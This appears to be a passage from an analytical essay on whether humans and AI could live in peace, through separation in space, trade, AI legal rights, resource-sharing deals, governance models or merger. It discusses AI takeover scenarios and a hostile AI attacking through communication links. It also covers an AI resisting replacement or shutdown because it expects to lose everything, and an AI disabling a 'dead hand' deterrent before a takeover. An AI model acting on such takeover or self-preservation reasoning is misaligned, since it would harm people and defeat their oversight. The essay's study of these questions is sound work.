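A small object can do as much damage as a much larger one if it moves fast enough. A one-tonne object at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 100 megatons of energy, twice as much as the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested. Launching it would take at least as much energy as humanity uses in six hours. At an acceleration a person could comfortably stand, it would need five weeks and 300 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun to reach that speed. An object launched from Mars would have to accelerate about 200 times as hard to reach full speed before hitting Earth. Such a weapon is therefore easier to use from far away, but the distance also gives the target more time to react.

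The table shows how much warning people on Earth would have of an object launched toward Earth from the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, if they saw the launch as soon as its light arrived.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Journey | Longest possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 420 years | 416 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 15 days |

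If the object travelled at a tenth of light speed, the defenders would have most of a lifetime to prepare. They could put a cloud of dust in its way, since hitting one gram of dust at that speed releases as much energy as 100 tonnes of TNT. If the object broke up far enough from Earth, most of the pieces would miss. If it travelled close to the speed of light, the defenders would have almost no warning except the launch, which they might not see.

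Ćirković wrote in 2019 that there had been no serious strategic studies of interstellar war. He thinks the defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. They could see better, would have their factories nearby and could gather their forces in one place, while an invader would have to carry everything across light years. Defenders who were losing could also destroy whatever the invader had come for. He also sees little point in invading, because the galaxy has billions of undefended stars. He therefore thinks the most likely attackers would be fanatics who want to spread an idea, and even they would find it easier to send messages.

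These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would try to conquer another star system, but they apply less well to an attacker who only wants to destroy a rival. Such an attacker doesn't need supply lines, has no use for the defender's resources and gains nothing from other, empty stars. Ćirković also makes an exception for a huge gap in technology. He considers such a gap very unlikely between two groups descended from humans, but it is what people fear between humanity and a superintelligence.

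His remark about messages is also less reassuring when the attacker is an AI. He suggests that a dangerous idea could travel as self-reproducing software. Between two groups of people, that might be a milder substitute for war. But a hostile AI could attack through the same communication links, as with Garrett's scattered settlements, and its target would have no warning before the message arrived.

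### More wars, fewer extinctions

Torres claims that settling the universe could raise the chance of human extinction, while Ćirković considers settlement the best protection against it. Separating the risk of war from the risk of extinction resolves part of the disagreement.

Suppose each pair of inhabited worlds has an independent 1 per cent chance per century of fighting a war that kills everyone on both. Increasing the number of worlds from two to ten increases the number of pairs from one to 45.

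| Inhabited worlds | At least one war | A given world dies | Every world dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 36% | 9% | Less than 1 in a million |

With ten worlds instead of two, war is much more common and each person is nearly nine times as likely to die in one, but the human species is far less likely to go extinct. So Torres could be right that settlement would bring more war and suffering, and Ćirković could still be right that it would make extinction less likely. Torres's conclusion about extinction holds only if something links the wars, such as alliances that draw in every world or a weapon that spreads from one to the next. Fenwick makes a similar point about Deudney, who suggests that we see no aliens because they either destroyed themselves in space or stayed at home. The winner of a war in space would still be there for us to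 see, which is also a problem for Garrett's explanation of the silence.

The benefit of many worlds goes only to those who live on them. If machines spread over ten worlds while people stayed on Earth, the machines would be in the bottom row and people would still have only one home. The machines could then survive almost any retaliation, so people would be less able to deter them, but the machines' ability to deter people would not weaken.

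Deudney recommends that humanity stay on Earth for at least a few centuries, while the leading space powers test asteroid deflection together and avoid a scramble for resources. According to Fenwick, he also thinks settlement would make AI more dangerous, because people on Earth could not stop a distant colony from building a hostile one. Fenwick objects that Deudney says too little in his book about the force needed to keep everyone on Earth. Bayesian Investor, a self-described adversary of Deudney, complains more broadly in *Book review* (2023) that Deudney offers little support for his prediction that his policies would turn out better than the alternatives.

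Staying on Earth is dangerous too. In his 2022 paper, Ćirković argues that worrying about wars in the distant future is hypocritical when people already have weapons that could destroy their only planet, a threat that will remain as long as they have no other home. Deudney might answer that people would take those weapons with them. A ban on human settlement also would not stop AI from leaving Earth unless it covered AI as well.

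### The first to leave

Danaher and Ćirković both rely on the abundance of space, since nobody needs to fight over one star when there are billions of others. But abundance doesn't prevent a contest if whoever leaves first can take most of the stars.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss decisions that rapid progress in AI could force on people early. They warn that the first country or company to use the solar system's resources could gain a lead that nobody else could close. If star systems are easier to defend than to capture, the way they are first divided could also last indefinitely.

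A small head start can lead to a very large advantage. If two machine industries both double every year and one starts five years earlier, it will stay 32 times as big as the other. If they keep growing at that rate until they have used up all the sunlight, the first will end up with 97 per cent of it. The latecomer can foresee this from the start, and its best time to act is before the leader is too far ahead. The conflict that separation was meant to end would then start again, with billions of times as much at stake.

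A faster ship can make up for a late start on a journey between stars, so leaving first matters less than it seems to. A ship at half the speed of light reaches a star 100 light years away in 200 years. A rival that leaves ten years later can arrive at the same time by travelling about 5 per cent faster. If the star is only 10 light years away, the rival would have to travel at the speed of light, which no ship can do. Whoever leaves first therefore gets the nearby stars, but the distant ones go to whoever builds the fastest ships. Ord found no physical reason to hurry, so the pressure comes only from rivals.

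This also complicates the hope that distance favours defence. If defence is easy, wars between star systems should be rare, but every claim becomes permanent, so being first is more urgent and the danger is greatest before and during departure. If attack is easy, an early claim is worth less because someone can take it later, but nobody is ever safe, and the danger is greatest after departure.

An agreement on how to divide space would reduce the pressure in both cases if people made it before anyone had a decisive lead. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but its signatories did not anticipate self-copying factories. Founders Pledge recommends more work on how to share the resources of space, especially in a world with advanced AI, over preparing for any particular weapon. An agreement between humans and AI would also have to bind the faster-growing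 party long after it stopped needing the other's consent.

### The handover

In 2018, Torres warned mostly about wars between worlds that people have yet to settle. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) looks at an earlier moment, the transfer of power from humans to AI. The essay appeared in October, shortly after Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity.

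Torres also criticizes *AI 2040*, a scenario in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy AI systems. Torres argues that advocates of such a future have not thought deeply about how the transition would happen. Torres writes that virtually all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want AI to take over, and that most would not change their minds if they heard more about the promised utopia. Torres presents this as a guess about what might happen and supports no response beyond debate and persuasion.

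The near-unanimous figure is exaggerated, since some people openly want AI to succeed humanity and many others have probably never thought about it. But even if a billion people were in favour, the rest would have good reason to object to a decision they had no part in. De Garis expected humanity to divide about evenly over whether to build such machines. Torres expects a tiny but powerful group to face almost everyone else, which would make an open war more one-sided but also give the small group more reason to act quickly and in secret.

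Sending the machines into space would not settle the dispute over whether to build them, because somebody would first have to build them on Earth. An agreement that gave people this planet and AI the rest of the solar system might look generous to those who want superintelligence, but it would give nearly all the sunlight and most of the planets to machines that other people had tried to prevent.

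## Whether peace is possible without separation

A weak party can live in peace next to a far stronger one. France could easily occupy Monaco but has recognised its independence since 1861. When the two quarrelled over taxes in 1962, France set up customs barriers on the border, and Monaco soon agreed that French citizens who had moved there recently would pay income tax to France. If people could live beside AI on similar terms, peace would not require separation. People have proposed trade, legal rights, an agreed division of resources and a merger of humans and AI as ways to achieve such a peace.

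### Trading with someone better at everything

Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at every task. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour designing software or repairing servers.

| One hour of work by | Designs | Or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | 100 | 10 |
| A person | 1 | 2 |

The AI could make 10 designs in the time it needs for one repair, while the person could make only half a design in the time they need for one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning that they give up less to make one than the AI does. If the AI trades four designs for each repair, the person can make two repairs in an hour and get eight designs, instead of making one. The AI gives eight designs for two repairs that would have kept it from making 20, so it gains 12.

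In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who applied the bargaining theory of war to AI, think such trade could last long after AI surpasses people at everything. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. Because there are infinitely many primes, any effort it spends maintaining its servers could instead go to finding more, so it might give people vaccine formulas in exchange for doing the maintenance. The better it becomes at finding primes, the more it gains from having people maintain the servers.

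An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of something it needs to run more copies than of time. If it is short of chips, it can keep people without worsening the shortage, because they don't need AI chips to live. But if it is short of energy, people use up what it lacks. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Humanity uses about 2.4 kilowatts per person, enough to run three Nvidia H100 chips, so an AI short of energy would gain from keeping a person only if that person were more useful to it than three chips.

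Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But waste heat would still limit how much energy anyone could use on Earth, so people and machines would be competing for shares of a limited total.

### Wages and property

Comparative advantage means people will have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on what they earn. In the example, an hour of the person's repairs saves the AI 12 minutes, so nobody will pay more for that hour than the price of 12 minutes of AI time. While chips are scarce and an hour of AI time sells for $500, the person can earn up to $100 an hour. If factories keep adding AI systems until an hour of AI time costs $1, the limit falls to 20 cents. The 20 cents would buy as many designs as the $100 did, because designs would be cheaper too. It would buy much less food, which takes land and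 energy that machines might also want.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some work, but for most of them it no longer covered the cost of their keep.

People own nearly all the land, mines and factories that machines would want, so they might not need wages and could live well on rent if the machines paid it. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they would. It shows only that trading is better than not trading, and an AI may do better still by stealing. An AI that gains 12 designs by hiring a person might gain far more by taking the land the person lives on. Salib and Goldstein add that trade in resources alone would protect people only until AI had bought what it wanted.

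The gains from trade do not restrain a thief who has no share in them. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the fortunes of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor. The country lost trade, but the Inquisition kept the money, and the king could do little to stop it. Similarly, one AI lineage might rob people and leave other lineages to bear the loss of trade.

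### Contracts for machines

Salib and Goldstein want the law to give humans and AIs more to lose from a fight. They start from the game below, in which "attack" means trying to permanently disempower the other side. The first number in each cell is the payoff to humans.

| Without AI rights | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

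This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates it. A company owns its AI, and the police and courts support the company's decision to shut it down. An AI that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80 per cent, so the company has good reason to replace it. The AI can foresee this, and threatening to punish it for resisting would make no difference because it already expects to lose everything.

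One possible remedy is to forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people then exploit the AI and the AI obeys, which gives people 3,500 and the AI 1,500. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 2,999. People would prefer to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but if they did, the AI would attack them. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will respect the ban for long, because anything it gains from the ban is a loss to them.

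Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Contracts matter most. In a single sale without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5 and the seller gets nothing. A seller can cheat in the same way, so neither side risks a deal and each is left with 1. If a contract lets the victim sue, cheating is worth only 2, while an honest sale is worth 3 to each side. The other two rights protect what the AI earns. Without property rights, its owner could take its pay, and if it couldn't sue for damage, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

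Salib and Goldstein think nobody could enforce a single contract in which humans and AI agree not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in and perhaps nobody to bring the case. An ordinary court could enforce a smaller contract, such as one to supply a vaccine. The two sides can also keep making small deals, whereas an attack would end them. If each deal yields 3 units, 1,667 deals yield more than the 5,000 units from a successful attack.

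The result is an assurance game, in which mutual attack is still possible. If the deals are worth 5,001 units in total, a side should cooperate only if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other will. If they are worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other will cooperate is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would build trust, because it would show AI that people meant to cooperate.

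They also cite evidence that trade is associated with peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence applies less well to AI. Saumitra Jha, who studied the Indian cities, attributed their tolerance to each group providing services that the other could not replicate, whereas an AI may be able to replicate everything people do.

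### What the deals are worth

The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that isn't always true. If each deal is worth a fraction *g* of the one before, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − *g*)

which is more than 5,000 only if *g* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would never reach 5,000, however long the trade lasted. Its discount would include the risk that people might repeal its rights or attack first.

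An attacker could also earn returns on the property it seized. Suppose each side has 3,000 units of property in peace, a successful attacker ends up with 5,000, and property yields 1 per cent per round. Each side then earns 33 units a round in peace, 30 from property and 3 from trade, while a successful attacker earns 50. Trade would have to be worth more than 20 units a round for peace to yield more than conquest. It could be worth that much, since Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts and chose their numbers only for illustration. But the value of trade depends on how much people can still add when AI can do everything they do, and comparative advantage doesn't determine that amount.

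Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI of moderate power, which could hurt humanity badly but could also lose a war. If an AI could win while losing almost nothing, they expect AI rights to make no difference: "We are dead either way." They think only an extremely powerful AI could do this, because it would have to win before people could destroy what it wanted. In a footnote, they suggest a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI if AI took over. Such a system would give AI something to lose, but an AI attempting a takeover would disable it first, and it could go off by accident.

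Rights would let AI grow rich, and a rich AI could buy weapons or make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI any right to improve itself, reproduce freely or keep its affairs private, and would make it report to regulators. Fines would start to work because AI would have money to lose. These limits last only while human institutions are strong enough to enforce them.

The people enforcing the arrangement could also undermine it. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want the most total wellbeing regardless of whose it is, might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AI. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge, and utilitarian employees then releasing AI that can overrule the vote. Salib and Goldstein's case for contracts doesn't depend on whether AI can feel anything, so this warning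 doesn't directly challenge it, but it does affect the ban on free reproduction. Anyone who valued an AI's happiness as much as a person's would have a reason to let happy AI systems multiply, which could overwhelm the arrangement.

His evidence that many people would do this is weak. He cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. He also lists marriages and friendships between leaders of AI companies and leaders of effective altruism, a charitable movement with utilitarian leanings. He concedes that perhaps none of them favours extinction, and the movement has funded much of the work to prevent it. Still, a single employee with enough access might be able to release an AI.

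### Land set aside

Humans and AI could divide the planet instead of sharing one economy. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a future in which Earth has zones for machines, zones for humans and zones where they mix. Property rights keep the peace, and the human zones ban machines that are as intelligent as people. In another of his futures, a single superintelligence runs the world, divides it into sectors with different ways of life and enforces the rules.

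The first arrangement could easily turn into the second, because only the stronger side could enforce the borders. In 1868, the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills of Dakota for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the government took the hills in 1877. A century later, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

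Other reserves have lasted. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants drive off visitors with bows and arrows. The islanders could not keep out a navy, but India chooses to leave them alone, and the island has little that anyone else wants. People in a reserve on Earth would be in a worse position if AI wanted their land or needed to release heat into the atmosphere they shared with it.

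The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that property law could also protect humans. AI systems would need it to deal with one another, and robbing humans could weaken the law that protects them all. That would help if the systems saw human property and their own as the same kind of thing. But European settlers in America kept strict property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

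### A share of the future

An agreement could also divide resources that nobody has yet. In 2025, Lukas Finnveden, Julian Stastny and other researchers explored deals with misaligned AI systems that are still too weak to take over. People would promise to pay such an AI later, perhaps with a share of future resources, if it revealed its goals or did honest work on safety.

Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of seizing everything. It should accept any promised share above 1 per cent if it is sure that people will hand it over. If it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that they will, the promised share has to be more than 10 per cent.

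Trusting developers is difficult for an AI because they control almost everything it sees and often test it with invented situations. Finnveden proposed reserving a special phrase for statements that developers guarantee to be true. Even an AI that believed a promise was sincere might doubt that the company, or its government, would honour it decades later.

People might break these deals, because they would still be the stronger side when payment was due. The deals could help people stay in control, but they wouldn't restrain an AI that had already become stronger than everyone it had made deals with.

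Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more lasting division in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They noted that digital minds could multiply very quickly, so giving every individual an equal share would be unworkable for people. If a million digital minds doubled in number every month, they would outnumber humanity in a little over a year. Ten months later, equal shares would leave people with about a thousandth of everything.

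Shulman and Bostrom also compared giving humans everything, giving digital minds everything, and giving digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They argued that the last option could be almost as good for each side as getting everything, because the total would be so large. Even 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Hendrycks doubts that anyone could control the future so precisely. People might have to choose between ensuring human survival and creating as much wellbeing as possible, and he fears what utilitarians would choose. On the figures above, a strict utilitarian would see losing the human share as a loss of about one part in 10,000.

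Humans with 0.01 per cent of the resources could not force AI to respect their share, so they would need an AI that kept its promises voluntarily. Keeping promises is a weaker requirement than caring about human happiness, but developers would still have to build it into the AI's goals. The agreement therefore wouldn't solve the problem of misaligned AI.

### Mutual benefit under governance

Peace might be more secure if humans and AI kept supplying each other's needs and institutions kept both in check. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, calls this "conditional mutualism under governance" and gives any state of society a score:

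*J* = α*S* + β*U* + γ*R* + δ*D* − λ*C*

*S* stands for safety, *U* for usefulness to each other, *R* for how easily people can reverse changes, *D* for AI's freedom to develop and *C* for conflict. The Greek letters are weights. The model assumes that society always changes in whatever direction raises *J* fastest. If *x* stands for the resources, trust and legitimacy of every person and AI, along with each AI's level of development, this gives

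rate of change of *x* = *b* − *Ax* − ν*x*³

where *b* is outside support and the last term stops growth from running away. *A* is restraint minus mutual benefit:

*A* = *Q* + γ*G* + λ*K* − β*M*

*Q* is each party's own limits, *G* is governance, *K* is the penalty for conflict and *M* is mutual benefit. (The paper writes δ in place of β here, although δ is the weight on AI's freedom in the first equation.)

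Chakraborty proves that if restraint at its weakest is stronger than mutual benefit at its strongest, society has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Because *A* is a matrix, this means that the smallest eigenvalue of the first three terms together exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the fourth. More governance makes this condition easier to meet.

A version with one quantity shows why the condition matters. With *b* and ν both set to 1, *x* always settles at about 0.68 if *A* is 1. If mutual benefit is so strong that *A* is −3, *x* settles at either 1.88 or −1.53, depending on where it starts. Mutual benefit can therefore leave a society better off, but without enough restraint it also makes a much worse outcome possible.

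Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version from 1,225 starting points. Humans and AI ended up coexisting in 52.5 per cent of the runs, AI dominated in 40.5 per cent, and the rest settled into a state that benefited neither side much. AI usually dominated when it was highly developed at the start. Since the outcome depended on the starting point, the simulated society cannot have met the condition in the proof. On a scale where well-governed coexistence scored 0.991, removing governance lowered the score to 0.320, and too much governance lowered it to 0.352 because it prevented domination but stifled useful AI.

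These figures describe the model's settings, not real-world odds. The proof also guarantees a single outcome, but not that it is a good one. If *b* is zero, for instance, every quantity settles at zero. The most doubtful assumption is that society always moves towards a higher *J*. Society doesn't do this in a prisoner's dilemma, so the model leaves out the main reason to fear conflict.

### Becoming one

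Some people think humans and AI can have lasting peace only by merging. Their favourite precedent is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestor was a free-living bacterium that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago, and now neither can live without the other.

Supporters of a merger argue that other arrangements will break down. In their view, an AI that people treat as a slave or a prisoner becomes too useful to restrain, and an AI that rules people will eventually have no reason to keep them. Supporters would therefore design AI that couldn't work without people. For example, it might need regular human feedback to keep functioning, or approval from several independent groups before it could move money or control weapons.

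The argument assumes a future in which people still matter and is about which arrangements are compatible with it. It gives no reason to expect that future, since rule by AI could be stable without people. Designed dependence is also easier to undo than evolved dependence. A cell cannot plan to replace its mitochondria, but an AI that could redesign itself might remove its need for people, much as Lo and Zhao's lineages invest in repairing themselves.

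Mitochondria are also a discouraging example for the weaker partner. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left, while the cell's nucleus holds the genes for more than 1,000 of the proteins they use. A person whose brain depended on a much larger artificial mind might similarly survive but decide little. People who refused to merge would still have the original problem, because they would face the combined minds as a separate and weaker party.

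### Peace without a say

Trade, legal rights, treaties and mergers might all keep people safe but still leave AI to decide what happens to the world. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects to that outcome even if the AI is kind. An employee of a large AI company told her that he would have preferred an alternative to permanent rule by AI but saw none, and that he feared extinction more. She found that many people in San Francisco considered such a "handover" one of the better outcomes. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, has argued for letting a godlike AI arrange the world as it chose, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

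Teslo asks how anyone could become sure of that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also sees no good account of how people would remain useful to one another. She thinks even the hopeful versions look "much closer to a kind of dystopia".

One reply is that most people already have very little say, since a single vote almost never decides an election and nobody chose the industrial revolution. But voters can join together to remove a government, and people could not remove a far stronger AI. Another reply is that a handover would be legitimate if people freely chose it. But their grandchildren would have had no part in the choice, and a right to take power back would matter only if the AI honoured it.

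Teslo's complaint is the strongest reason to want separate futures, because it would still apply if humans and AI were at peace. The case for separation then depends on self-government, so showing that people could be safe without separation does not fully answer it.

Some self-government is possible without leaving Earth. About 400,000 Amish people in North America decide together which machines to allow, while their neighbours use them all. In 1972, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish control much of their daily life but have almost no influence over the future of the country around them, and they rely on its courts and army. People in a reserve beside a much stronger AI might be in a similar position.

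A separate world could offer more, because its people could also decide what their whole society should become. But they would have to run it without a powerful AI, or keep control of any they brought. Otherwise they could hand over their future to AI as completely as the people they left behind did.
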